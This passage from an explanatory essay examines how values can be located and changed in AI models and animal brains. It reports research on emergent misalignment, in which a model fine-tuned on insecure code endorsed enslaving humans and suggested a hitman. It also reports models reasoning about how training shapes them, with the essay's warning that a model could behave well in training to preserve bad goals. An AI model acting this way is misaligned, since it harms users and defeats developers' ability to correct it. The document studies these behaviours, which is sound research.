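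The results on decisions are also more relevant to values than the results on stories. Someone who dislikes patriotism can still recognize it in a story, so making a model detect more patriotism in a text doesn't necessarily make the model more patriotic.

### When two values conflict

Values matter most when an agent can't satisfy all of them. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) studied requests in which two values conflict. In one, a user wants a glowing review of a cousin's café but has never been there, so the model has to choose between being helpful and being honest. A separate language model scored each response from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each value, and the difference between the two scores showed which value the response favored.

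Che and Wu wanted to predict and steer conflicts between values for which they had no labeled examples. Their method gives each value a number, called a loading, on a direction shared by all the conflicts. If the examples imply that honesty's loading is 3 higher than helpfulness's and privacy's is 2 higher, then honesty's loading should be 1 higher than privacy's, even with no examples of conflicts between those two. Across five models, such predictions ranked a randomly chosen response that favored one value above one that favored the other 69 to 81 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent).

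For steering, they calculated a direction for each pair of values from the other 15 pairs, then held Qwen2.5-7B's activations at a fixed level along it:

h ← h + (α − u · h)u

Here h is the list of activations, u is the direction (with length 1) and α is the chosen level. The intervention sets the activations' level along u to α, whatever it was before, and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. This makes it a hard intervention, unlike most steering. Changing α from negative to positive changed the difference between the two scores by 42.8 points on average over eight pairs. Directions fitted to each pair's own examples changed it by 59.0 points, and random directions by 3.2. However, some individual random directions had large effects, and the averages come without margins of error.

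Che and Wu also steered each conflict with directions fitted to other pairs. In 86 percent of 90 such tests, the outcome shifted by more than 10 points in the intended direction. This is good evidence of reach, since the direction came from different conflicts. It is weaker evidence of specificity, because the method uses a single shared direction. The edits for different pairs all lie along nearly the same line, and the loadings determine only which way along it each edit moves.

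The shared line seems to run from helpfulness and respect for the user's choices at one end to protective values, such as harmlessness and privacy, at the other. Seven of the eight pairs in the steering experiment involve helpfulness or autonomy. The exception, honesty against wellbeing, showed only a small effect. Che and Wu also used ten pairs to predict the order of honesty and privacy, and got it wrong. When they repeated the calculation on resampled requests, the prediction was wrong 88 percent of the time in Qwen2.5-14B. Steering along this line can make a model more or less protective, but a developer who wants the model to put honesty before privacy would probably need a different direction.

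## Changing values by further training

Developers who want to change a language model's values usually train it further, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they trained Llama to vote like a simulated citizens' assembly. In training, developers choose only the examples or the rewards, not a direction and a layer as they would when steering the model. The training algorithm then adjusts millions or billions of weights in whatever way makes the desired outputs more likely.

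Suppose a developer retrains the planner and the table agent to fetch blue balls, using only rooms 1 to 20. Training can achieve this in the table agent by rewriting 20 stored actions, which affects no other rooms, and in the planner by changing only the target color, which affects nearly all the other rooms. A broad change after narrow training is therefore evidence that much of an agent's behavior depends on some shared part. It doesn't show which part, since swapping the colors throughout the planner's map would have much the same effect as changing its target color.

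### Broad misalignment from insecure code

In the best-known case of a broad change after narrow training, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). Every answer contained a security flaw, with no comment or explanation. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new requests. But it also said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband.

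To measure this, the researchers asked eight open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another language model rated 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned and none of the original model's, so the training had a reach of 0.20 on these questions. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The rate also depends on the questions. On a set of 48 the researchers fixed in advance, it was only 6 percent for GPT-4o, as Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

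Betley and colleagues trained other models for comparison. Training on secure code did not make a model broadly misaligned, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they didn't show the same broad change. The insecure-code models, which did show it, generally still refused such requests. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the code matters as well as the code itself.

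The comparison with requested insecure code supports this most directly, because the code was the same. But the result doesn't hold for every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version.

How often a model gives misaligned answers also depends on the format of the question. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers, which often produced numbers such as 666. They deleted the instruction and trained a copy of GPT-4o on the sequences. The copy gave misaligned answers more often when the format of a question was closer to that of the training data. The insecure-code models also gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer inside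 a Python template, even models whose answers to ordinary questions had seemed unaffected by the training. A shard theorist would expect this, since contexts like those in training should activate whatever training strengthened.

A developer can't always tell from reading the data what a model will learn from it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate number sequences. They removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

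### Looking for the part that changed

One explanation is that safe behavior in many domains depends on a shared set of directions in a model's activations. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning in one domain can weaken or reverse these directions, which worsens behavior in the others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes a way to trace such a direction to its sources. Researchers estimate the direction for each fine-tuned model by contrasting aligned and misaligned responses. They then copy the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, from the fine-tuned model into the original one and measure how much each head contributes to the direction.

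Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a researcher needs only a plain-language description of a trait to find its vector. An automatic procedure uses the description to collect activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't, and the vector is the difference between the two averages.

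Subtracting a multiple of the vector while the model runs suppresses the trait. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that Chen and colleagues used these vectors to change how misaligned a model became, both during and after fine-tuning. Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning doesn't undo the training, so the misaligned behavior can return once the steering stops.

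Nadaf examined more closely whether such directions cause the broad change. To find them before any harmful training, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in the response's activations therefore came from how the speaker was described. In each of four domains, including code and sports, Nadaf summarized these differences by a subspace consisting of four directions, out of a possible 5,120, and all their combinations. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

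After fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the figure fell to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, made as many as 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned, while at least 98 percent of the answers remained coherent.

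The fall to zero is less impressive than it looks, because the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was training on. Its score for giving such advice went from 0.902 to 0.000. A developer could get the same result by not training the model at all. (Both figures come from the same ratings of how aligned the answers were, so they would tend to fall together.)

Removing the subspace after fine-tuning is a better test of whether changing it reverses the broad change. This eliminated 36 percent of the misaligned answers (95 percent confidence interval: 17 to 52 percent), while removing a random subspace had almost no effect. The remaining misalignment may depend on other parts of the network, or the removal may have been too weak. Lasting edits to the weights did worse. After one such edit, misalignment returned with the same small amount of steering as in the unedited model, and about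 97 percent of the direction had re-formed inside the subspace that the edit should have cleared.

These results make the subspace a better candidate for a locus than Gemma's preference vector, since removing that vector left nearly all of Gemma's choices unchanged. The subspace's specificity is less clear. Coherence is a weak check of it, because a coherent answer may still rest on false beliefs.

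Training can also work against an intervention. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning raised its misalignment from 24 to 51 percent. They attribute the rise to training compensating for steering that pushed the model too far the other way. They ran each condition only once, but the result suggests that developers who subtract a bad trait during training may end up with more of it.

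### Value rankings from one stage of training to the next

Developers train an assistant in several stages, and each may change its values. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) follows these changes in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers released its training data and a copy of the model from every stage. The researchers gave the model 43,960 queries, each of which brings two of 265 values into conflict without naming them. A language model judged how strongly each response favored either value. The researchers then treated every query as a match between two values and scored each value from the results.

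The rankings changed most during fine-tuning on example answers and during direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers and also produced most of the hidden-valence effect in OLMo-2. They changed little during the final stage of reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest this is because that stage rewarded only answers that a program could verify, which gave the model little information about values. Values related to safety, such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma, rose during fine-tuning and fell during direct preference optimization. Values such as luxury and sexual freedom rose as the safety values fell, although the developers had not intended to make the model less safe.

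Refusals make these rankings hard to interpret. For some values, the response that favors the value most is usually a refusal. A model that won't help someone copy protected material is counted as valuing intellectual property, but it may simply refuse a lot of requests. The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of its most favorable responses that were refusals. Across the 265 values, this score correlated strongly and positively with the rankings of Claude models, and strongly and negatively with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Much of the apparent difference in values between these models could be a difference in how readily they refuse.

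The researchers then wrote new queries that models were less likely to refuse, and none of the responses used for scoring were refusals. The changes in Olmo's rankings still correlated with the refusal scores, though less strongly. The researchers conclude that many safety-related values rise and fall together because of a common factor. If so, the 265 named values may correspond to far fewer loci. Similarly, Che and Wu found that their edits for different pairs of values all moved the model along nearly the same line.

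The study also tried to predict the changes from the training data and the model as it was before training. For training on pairs of answers, the predicted shift in a value k was

shift(k) = average of (a_chosen − a_rejected) · r_k,

where a_chosen and a_rejected are the model's activations for the better and worse answers, and r_k is a direction calculated from responses that express the value. If the better answers lie further along the direction for playfulness than the worse ones, playfulness should rise relative to values with smaller shifts. For training on example answers, the researchers compared each example with the answer the model would have given on its own.

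Predicted and actual changes correlated positively for most of the models tested, but the researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive". A text encoder, which has no access to the model, predicted the effects of example answers better than the model's own activations did. The activations were better predictors for pairs of answers and for narrow data. On a dataset of buggy code, the encoder failed to predict that some safety-related values would fall, because the requests looked harmless, while predictions from the activations correlated moderately with the actual changes.

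The formula leaves out the model's existing behavior, and one of its predictions failed as a result. In a dataset meant to teach harmlessness, the better answers were safer than the worse ones, so the method predicted that Olmo would become safer. Olmo became less safe, because even the better answers were less safe than what it would have said anyway. The researchers also swapped the better and worse answers in another dataset, and found it easier to make Olmo safer than less safe with the same pairs. What a model learns therefore depends on the values it already has, as with the maze agents whose earlier goals limited how much value new features could acquire.

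*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* addresses tsvibt's fourth question, how a different process would have produced different values. The researchers used the directions to make predictions but didn't test whether changing them changes the model's answers, so the paper doesn't identify loci.

### Ambiguous choices

Training data are often consistent with more than one value. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) creates this ambiguity deliberately. In one example, a patient always chooses doctors who spend time explaining the options, and all of these doctors happen to practice family medicine. An assistant that has learned what the patient values will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has learned the coincidence will recommend family doctors.

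Each test begins with 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. The user might always prefer an AI system that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The test question then offers a system that avoids harm and writes informally, and one that is fair and writes formally. The model has generalized the value if it predicts that the user will choose the first system, and the style if it predicts the second. Human raters helped select features, such as formality, that most people consider shallow.

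Nine models each answered 12,000 questions, and on average they followed the value 30 percent of the time. All nine scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to generalize the underlying value helped somewhat, but they still scored below 50 percent.

The user's choices support both explanations equally well, so favoring style isn't exactly a mistake. The result shows which explanation models favor when the evidence fits both. The examples were also in the prompt, so no weights changed, and the models were predicting someone else's choices. That limits how much the benchmark can show about the values a model acquires in training. Even so, it is a useful contrast to the insecure-code experiments, where models generalized from flawed code to something like malice. Ashkinaze and colleagues found the opposite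 tendency, so we can't assume that models always extract the deepest pattern in their data.

### The model and the character

Training on code may have made the model malicious by changing which character it plays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, because predicting text requires understanding the people who wrote it or appear in it. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users talk to.

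On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant. A person who slips flaws into someone's code without saying so is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. If the user asked for the flaws, the same code is evidence only that the Assistant follows instructions. The account also fits a case in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds later gave the number of US states as 38, since someone who uses those names is probably living in the nineteenth century.

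Nadaf contrasts this with a less psychological explanation, that the weights useful for a narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behavior. The persona subspace existed before fine-tuning and could cause misalignment by itself, which favors the more psychological explanation. But the evidence from the start of training is mixed. The first adjustment on insecure code pushed Qwen toward misaligned answers about 7 percent more than the first adjustment on the educational version did. An adjustment on ordinary, harmless conversations pushed it further than either, which is hard to explain if the push depends mainly on what the data imply about the speaker.

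Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute beliefs, goals and values to the characters in a model's text, but riskier to attribute them to the model itself. This distinction matters for the interventionist definition because an experimenter has to decide which agent's behavior to measure.

If the agent is the Assistant, the class of situations should include only those in which the Assistant is speaking. The loci are still parts of the network, because the character has no other machinery. An edit that makes the Assistant more honest across many conversations would change its values, while an edit that makes the network write as somebody else would replace the agent. It is unclear which of these training on insecure code did, but the specificity checks can help distinguish them. If the fine-tuned Assistant kept its knowledge, manner and unrelated preferences but now wished people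 harm, we would have reason to say that its values had changed. If all of these changed together, it would be more accurate to say that a different character had replaced it.

If the agent is the model, the class of situations has to include every character the model can play. The Assistant's honesty would then have little reach, because a prompt can make the model write as a liar. Gemma's preference vector would have more reach, since it steered choices under all the personas tested. But adding it throughout a conversation made different choices more likely depending on the persona. At this level, a model might have no values apart from a tendency to write plausible text, or it might have aims of its own.

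Marks and colleagues illustrate these possibilities with two pictures. In one, the model is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask for reasons nobody understands. In the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. They are unsure how much of an AI system's behavior their account explains. One reason for caution is that the assistant's probe almost completely failed to predict the preferences of a Qwen model fine-tuned to be a sadist, which suggests that training can do more than select a familiar character.

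A developer may need to know about both agents. An edit that improves the Assistant's values does little good if an ordinary prompt can switch the model to a character that the edit doesn't affect. But an edit that makes every character kinder would make the model worse at writing villains, which many people would count as a loss of competence.

### Models that reason about their own training

Changing an agent's values by training is more complicated when the agent knows that training may change it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes examples found in transcripts of routine tests at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems. The language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a misaligned action now could be reinforced and become more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future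 situations. The tests did not mention training or future models, and nobody had prompted it to think about them.

Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals it believed its developers wanted. They warn that a model with bad goals could reason the same way and behave well during training so that training wouldn't change those goals. Their best guess is that the reasoning grew out of elaborate thinking about rewards and tests during reinforcement learning.

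The transcripts come from tests, so they don't show whether this reasoning affected what GLM-5.3 learned. But OpenAI found similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes avoided behavior that training might reinforce, and sometimes asked its developers to exclude an output from training or give it a negative reward. At other times it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead with the behavior anyway.

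Suppose the planner can tell when it is in training, and knows that training will change its target color if it keeps fetching red balls. It could fetch blue balls in every training room and collect the full reward. Training would then strengthen its habit of fetching blue balls during training, and its target color could remain red. A developer who tested the planner in similar rooms would find a reach close to 1 and conclude that it now valued blue balls, but it would still fetch the red ball in a room it recognized as real.

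In reinforcement learning, each adjustment to the weights depends on what the agent just did. If the agent's existing values guide what it does in training, those values help determine the adjustments and also affect its later behavior directly. This breaks Woodward and Hitchcock's condition that an intervention must not result from something that affects the outcome by another route, so the developer can't attribute the later behavior to the rewards alone. Training on a fixed set of example answers is less exposed to this problem, because the agent doesn't choose the answers. Editing target color directly avoids the problem, as long as the planner can't tamper with the edit.

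Update-aware reasoning also makes alignment tests harder to interpret. OpenAI points out that a model may correctly recognize an alignment test but wrongly guess that it will be rewarded for following every instruction. Its answer then depends on its beliefs about the grader as well as its values. By the end of one reinforcement learning run, the model's reasoning about tests and rewards had become so elaborate that OpenAI's researchers found it hard to tell whether it thought it was being tested.

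Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. These measurements could help a developer distinguish a trait that the rewards favor from one that an agent preserves through its own choices. An agent that reliably acts to keep its goals seems to have another value, a wish to stay as it is. If that wish has a locus, a developer may need to find it before training can change the agent's other values.

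## Interventions on wanting in animal brains

Animals can help show whether the interventionist definition fits agents whose wants no developer chose. Psychologists have also spent decades working out whether an animal does something because it wants the result. One of their main methods is to change the animal's attitude to the result and see whether its behavior changes.

### Making food unattractive

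Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson introduced the outcome devaluation method in the early 1980s. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter makes the food unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill of it or by pairing it with illness. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it delivers nothing. A rat that was pressing to get the food should now press less. If the rat was pressing out of habit, because the lever itself triggers the movement, it should press as much as before.

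The last step has to take place without food, because if the lever still delivered it, even a rat acting from habit could learn from the unpleasant mouthfuls to stop pressing. Without food, the rat can adjust only by combining what it already knows about the lever with its new dislike of the food. Similarly, when the planner's target color changes, it walks to a different alcove without any retraining.

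A full stomach might also reduce pressing by making an animal sluggish rather than by making it want the food less. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) describes a control for this. Before one test, mice spent 45 minutes drinking the flavor of liquid food they had earned by pressing. Before another, they drank a different flavor. They drank similar amounts both times, but mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavor they had earned.

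Devaluation can reveal differences between animals whose earlier choices looked alike. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, 11 cocaine-exposed rats and 11 unexposed rats learned to press a lever for a new kind of pellet. On the last day of training, they pressed an average of 308 and 394 times respectively, and the groups did not differ significantly over the whole of training. The researchers then devalued the pellet and tested the rats without delivering any. Cocaine had made pressing habitual, so the exposed rats' pressing no longer depended on the pellet's value to them.

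The devaluation test also records choices, as a defender of revealed preference could point out, but those choices are informative because experimenters first changed the rats' attitude to the pellet. One animal's choices can also conflict. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats whose food had made them ill kept pressing the lever for it, but visited the food tray less often than rats whose food was safe. They seemed to work for something they no longer wanted. Shard theory can easily accommodate this because it expects several separate influences on behavior. But it would count the pressing habit as one of the rat's narrow values, whereas devaluation researchers contrast habits with actions that serve a goal.

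Adams found that pressing is sensitive to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training, as *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts. Later results are less tidy:

- Rats that pressed for alcohol remained sensitive after at least 100 sessions, although individuals varied, according to *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*.
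- *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports a kind of learning in which rats are insensitive to devaluation at the start.
- When rats had two levers that delivered different foods, even those with past exposure to cocaine pressed less for the devalued one, as *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* shows.

Whether an animal acts from habit therefore depends on its situation as well as its history. A devaluation result, like a reach score, applies only to situations similar to those tested.

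### Switching on hunger

Devaluation changes what an animal wants by acting on its stomach, so it doesn't identify a locus in the brain. Researchers have come closer to one with AgRP neurons, which produce a protein called AgRP. These cells are in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps regulate bodily needs, and they become more active when an animal goes without food. Researchers can also activate them in a well-fed mouse by making them sensitive to light or to a particular drug. In an early experiment, activating only 800 of them with light made mice eat voraciously within minutes, without any training. It did not make them drink.

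Later recordings showed that AgRP neurons fall silent within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before it takes a bite, so it was unclear how they could drive eating. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, activated the neurons in fed mice for an hour with no food present, then stopped the stimulation and provided food. The mice ate nearly as much as they would have after an overnight fast, and delaying the food by 30 minutes reduced this only modestly. The neurons must therefore cause some lasting change elsewhere that drives eating after they stop firing. By contrast, activating thirst neurons for an hour before water was available had no effect, although activating them while it was available raised the average number of licks from 3 to 508.

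The mice would also work for food. Chen and colleagues gave them a lever that required more presses for each successive pellet, and another lever that did nothing. *AgRP Neural Circuits Mediate Adaptive Behaviors in the Starved State* (Padilla, Qiu and colleagues, 2016) tested whether mice would take risks. The researchers gave mice electric shocks in one of two chambers, later put food in that chamber, either within reach or under the floor, and measured how long the mice spent there. They also used a raised maze with exposed platforms, which mice tend to avoid.

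| Behavior | With AgRP neurons activated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Food eaten after one minute of activation | 0.34 g | 0.14 g without activation |
| Presses on the food lever | 223 | 28 on the lever that did nothing |
| Time in the shock chamber, food within reach | 40.0% | 22.7% in control mice |
| Time in the shock chamber, food under the floor | 45.6% | 22.7% in control mice |
| Share of distance traveled on exposed parts of the maze | 48.2% | 30.7% in control mice |
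| Total distance traveled in the maze | 3,148 cm | 2,024 cm in control mice |

The extra time in the shock chamber doesn't seem to reflect a general loss of fear. When Padilla and colleagues repeated the test with fasted mice and no food, the mice spent only 25.7 percent of their time in that chamber. But the neurons affect more than the pursuit of food. Activating them also made mice move around more in general and made male mice less aggressive toward intruders in their home cage. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* (2025) reports that changing AgRP activity also changes how much mice explore unfamiliar objects.

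Some effects depend on the animal's other states. Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*, studied virgin female mice, which normally ignore or care for other females' pups. Hunger made many of them attack pups, and activating AgRP neurons increased these attacks in fed mice. However, only about 60 percent of equally hungry females became aggressive, according to Neuroscience News' *Hungry Brain Rewrites Emotional Priorities*, and the balance of two reproductive hormones affected which ones did. An average across all females would hide this dependence. The hungry females still behaved normally toward adult mice and prey.

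### A value, a drive or a signal?

AgRP neurons are arguably part of a mouse's values under the interventionist definition. Activating them makes a mouse seek food in situations as different as an ordinary cage, a lever task and a chamber it has learned to fear. Their normal activity also seems to contribute to normal eating, as the definition's third condition requires. Inhibiting them can stop mice from eating, although *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* (2025) notes that destroying them did not reduce eating in every experiment. *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake* (2025) studied drugs that imitate gut hormones. The drugs inhibited AgRP neurons and suppressed appetite, and activating the neurons with light partly restored it.

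But AgRP neurons may instead carry information about what the body needs. They respond to hormones that reflect the body's energy stores, and a fed mouse behaves much like a starving one when they are active. Activating them may give the mouse something like a false belief that it is short of energy, without changing its underlying wish to stay fed. The same doubt applies to the edits to the maze network's channel 55, which probably changed only where the cheese appeared to be.

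Information about energy should be useful for more than eating, just as the planner's map is useful for both lighting lamps and fetching balls. Padilla and colleagues found evidence of this by activating separate pathways from AgRP neurons. Activating the fibers that run to the medial amygdala, a region involved in social behavior, made mice eat more and made males less aggressive toward intruders. Activating the fibers that run to another part of the hypothalamus increased eating 2.5 times as much, but did not significantly change aggression. Different brain regions may therefore use the same information for different purposes. The second pathway would then be a better candidate for a desire for food than AgRP neurons as a whole, although the separation is incomplete because both pathways affect eating.

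Mice did not press a lever to turn AgRP neurons off, which is evidence against the traditional view that hunger is a drive, an unpleasant state that an animal eats to escape. Chen and colleagues also let mice press a lever to turn the neurons on. Mice that had trained with food nearby pressed often, even when the food was later absent, while mice that had trained without food hardly pressed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the activity makes food more rewarding but isn't rewarding in itself.

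AgRP activity can also leave a lasting preference. Chen and colleagues gave mice calorie-free strawberry and orange gels. On four days they activated the neurons before offering the less preferred flavor, but not before offering the other. When the mice later had both gels, they preferred the flavor they had originally liked less. This preference remained when the neurons were no longer being stimulated, so although AgRP activity helped create it, it must be stored elsewhere. This supports shard theory's claim that past reinforcement forms new attractions. In a similar experiment with pellets, one night of free access to the pellets was enough to remove the attraction.

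These results suggest that AgRP neurons turn information about the body into a temporary appetite. A temporary appetite can count as a value under the definition, just as a mood can if it changes only what someone prefers. Even if tsvibt is right that human values are spread through the whole mind, mice have at least one powerful want that experimenters can control through a small group of cells. However, experimenters can use these cells only to make a mouse want food more or less, whereas they can give the planner an arbitrary new goal by changing its target color.

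### Changing what an offer is worth

The orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, seems to represent the value of particular options. Animals with damage there adjust their behavior less when an outcome is devalued. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, distinguish three groups of neurons in this region in monkeys choosing between juices. One group tracks the value of an individual offer, another tracks which juice the monkey chooses, and the third tracks the value of the chosen offer. Because these groups are identified by observation, the barometer problem applies, and their activity may track value or choice without influencing what the monkey does.

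In 2020 the same laboratory reported an intervention. Neurons that track the value of juice A are mixed together with those that track juice B, so an electrode can't stimulate only one kind. The researchers got around this by using the fact that these neurons adjust to the range of values on offer. If a certain increase in firing covers a wider range of values for A than for B, the same small boost to both kinds of neuron should raise the value of A by more:

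increase in value = extra firing × (range of values ÷ range of firing rates).

Suppose, for example, that both kinds of neuron fire between 0 and 20 times a second. In one session, offers of A are worth between 0 and 10 units, and offers of B between 0 and 4. If stimulation added two spikes a second to each kind, it would add 2 × 10/20 = 1 unit to the value of A, but only 2 × 4/20 = 0.4 units to the value of B, so the monkey should become more likely to choose A. If B had the wider range, the monkey should become more likely to choose B.

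Two monkeys chose between pairs of juices, and the researchers applied a weak current in about half the trials. The current tended to shift choices toward the juice whose offers had the wider range. Across sessions, the shift correlated with the difference in range at 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so the difference explained about 28 and 8 percent of the variation. In 33 pairs of sessions, the researchers kept the electrode position and the two juices the same and changed only the amounts on offer. The shift usually changed in the predicted direction. The monkeys also responded faster under stimulation, as they normally do when the offers are better, and their choices did not become more erratic.

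A current at least twice as strong had a different effect in an experiment where the monkeys saw one offer after the other. Stimulation during either offer made them favor the other one, so it seems to have interfered with working out what the offer they were seeing was worth. Stimulation during the second offer also made choices more variable, perhaps because the monkeys were comparing the two offers then.

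These experiments support the idea of a utility function as a working component, since changing a signal that represents value changed what the monkeys chose. But the component doesn't hold a fixed score for each outcome, because the same firing rate represents different values in different sessions, and neurons that track one juice can switch to another when the juices on offer change. The experimenters also changed how much an offer seemed to be worth, not the standard by which the monkey judged it. Gilg and colleagues' edits to Gemma had the same limitation. The monkeys may have chosen as if there were more juice on offer, without liking either juice more.

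It is also unclear how much the brain depends on this region for such choices. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found that inactivating the middle part of the region in rats did not change how they chose between goods. Their earlier experiment on the outer part had also found no effect. The inactivation did work, because it disrupted the same rats' performance on a task with rising costs. However, *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that inactivating the region in mice made their choices more variable. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) points out that several other regions also represent value and that manipulating them affects decisions too. The brain may therefore have backups, as Gemma seems to, in which case inactivating one region would not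 show how much choices normally depend on it.

### The reward theory of desire

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder use findings about the brain to say what a desire is. They start from what desires do, such as motivating intentional action, and look for the brain system that does it. They conclude that this is the reward system, which drives a form of learning. In their sense, a reward is whatever triggers this learning, whether or not the animal has earned it. According to Pober's *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024), they hold that to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward.

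The reward system constantly estimates how much reward is coming and registers how much arrives. It learns from the difference:

learning signal = reward received − reward expected.

If an animal expects 2 units of reward and receives 5, the signal is +3, and the animal becomes more likely to repeat what it did. Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, a novice dancer whose partner smiles when he gets a step right. If the smile produces a positive signal in Juan's brain, he wants the smile, or something it indicates, such as his partner's approval. He can have this desire while asleep, because the desire is a matter of how his reward system would respond.

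The theory handles a case that is awkward for the interventionist definition. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, but gets no pleasure from it and can't say why. Most people would deny that he wants the radios to be on. Arpaly and Schroeder can agree, because turning on a radio doesn't act as a reward for him. But suppose a small part of his brain causes the behavior, and switching it off would stop him in every room while leaving everything else about him intact. That part would meet all three of the definition's conditions and count as one of his values. Outcome devaluation might show that the man is acting from habit, which is a reason to use it alongside the definition's conditions.

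Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but argues that Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong states. In one of Pober's examples, Marge is disgusted by the idea of frog legs, but she tries them out of politeness and loves them. Because they turned out to be rewarding, Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she wanted them all along. In another, Homer's mouth waters at a candy bar he loved as a child, but he finds it too sweet when he eats it. Because he received no reward, the theory seems to imply that he didn't want it. Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that Marge and Homer were both mistaken about what would satisfy their desires. For example, Marge might always have wanted food that tastes like chicken, without knowing that frog legs do.

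Pober's main argument is that a desire has to move someone to get a thing before they have it, but the brain registers received reward only when the thing arrives. In an experiment Pober describes, monkeys learned to press a lever for juice when a light came on. Early in training, their reward systems produced a learning signal when the juice arrived. Later, the signal came when the light turned on and no longer when the juice arrived. Pober therefore identifies desires with states that make the reward system predict reward when it detects a cue, such as the light.

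Arpaly and Schroeder had considered this option and rejected it because predictions can be true or false and desires can't. Pober replies that a desire and a belief can represent the same state of affairs, such as sunshine in Boston tomorrow, but that a person should treat them differently. Someone who sees clouds the next morning should give up the belief but has no such reason to give up the desire.

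The disagreement affects how to judge people with addictions. Addictive drugs make the reward system overestimate how rewarding the drug will be. Arpaly and Schroeder treat the extra motivation this creates as separate from desire, which reduces the person's blame for acting on it. In Pober's version, the inflated expectation is part of the desire, so that excuse fails. Pober acknowledges that neuroscientists dispute whether the brain circuit Schroeder identified computes reward, and so leaves open which circuit realizes desires.

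The two versions predict different results from an intervention. If an experimenter changed only what a rat's brain registers as rewarding on arrival, the rat would behave as before until it had learned from the new rewards, after which its behavior might shift broadly. Changing what the rat expects to be rewarding could redirect it at once. Pober's version is therefore closer to the interventionist definition, which defines values by the states that guide behavior now.

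Schroeder's view separates desire from behavior much further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) points out that the view allows a creature to have desires even if it can't move or feel, as long as it can represent things and learn from them in the right way. The interventionist definition can't easily assign values to such a creature, because it has no behavior to change. The theories also disagree about systems that act but no longer learn. Taken literally, Schroeder's view implies that the maze network had no desires after training ended, even though it still went to the cheese.

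## Experiments that could tell the definitions apart

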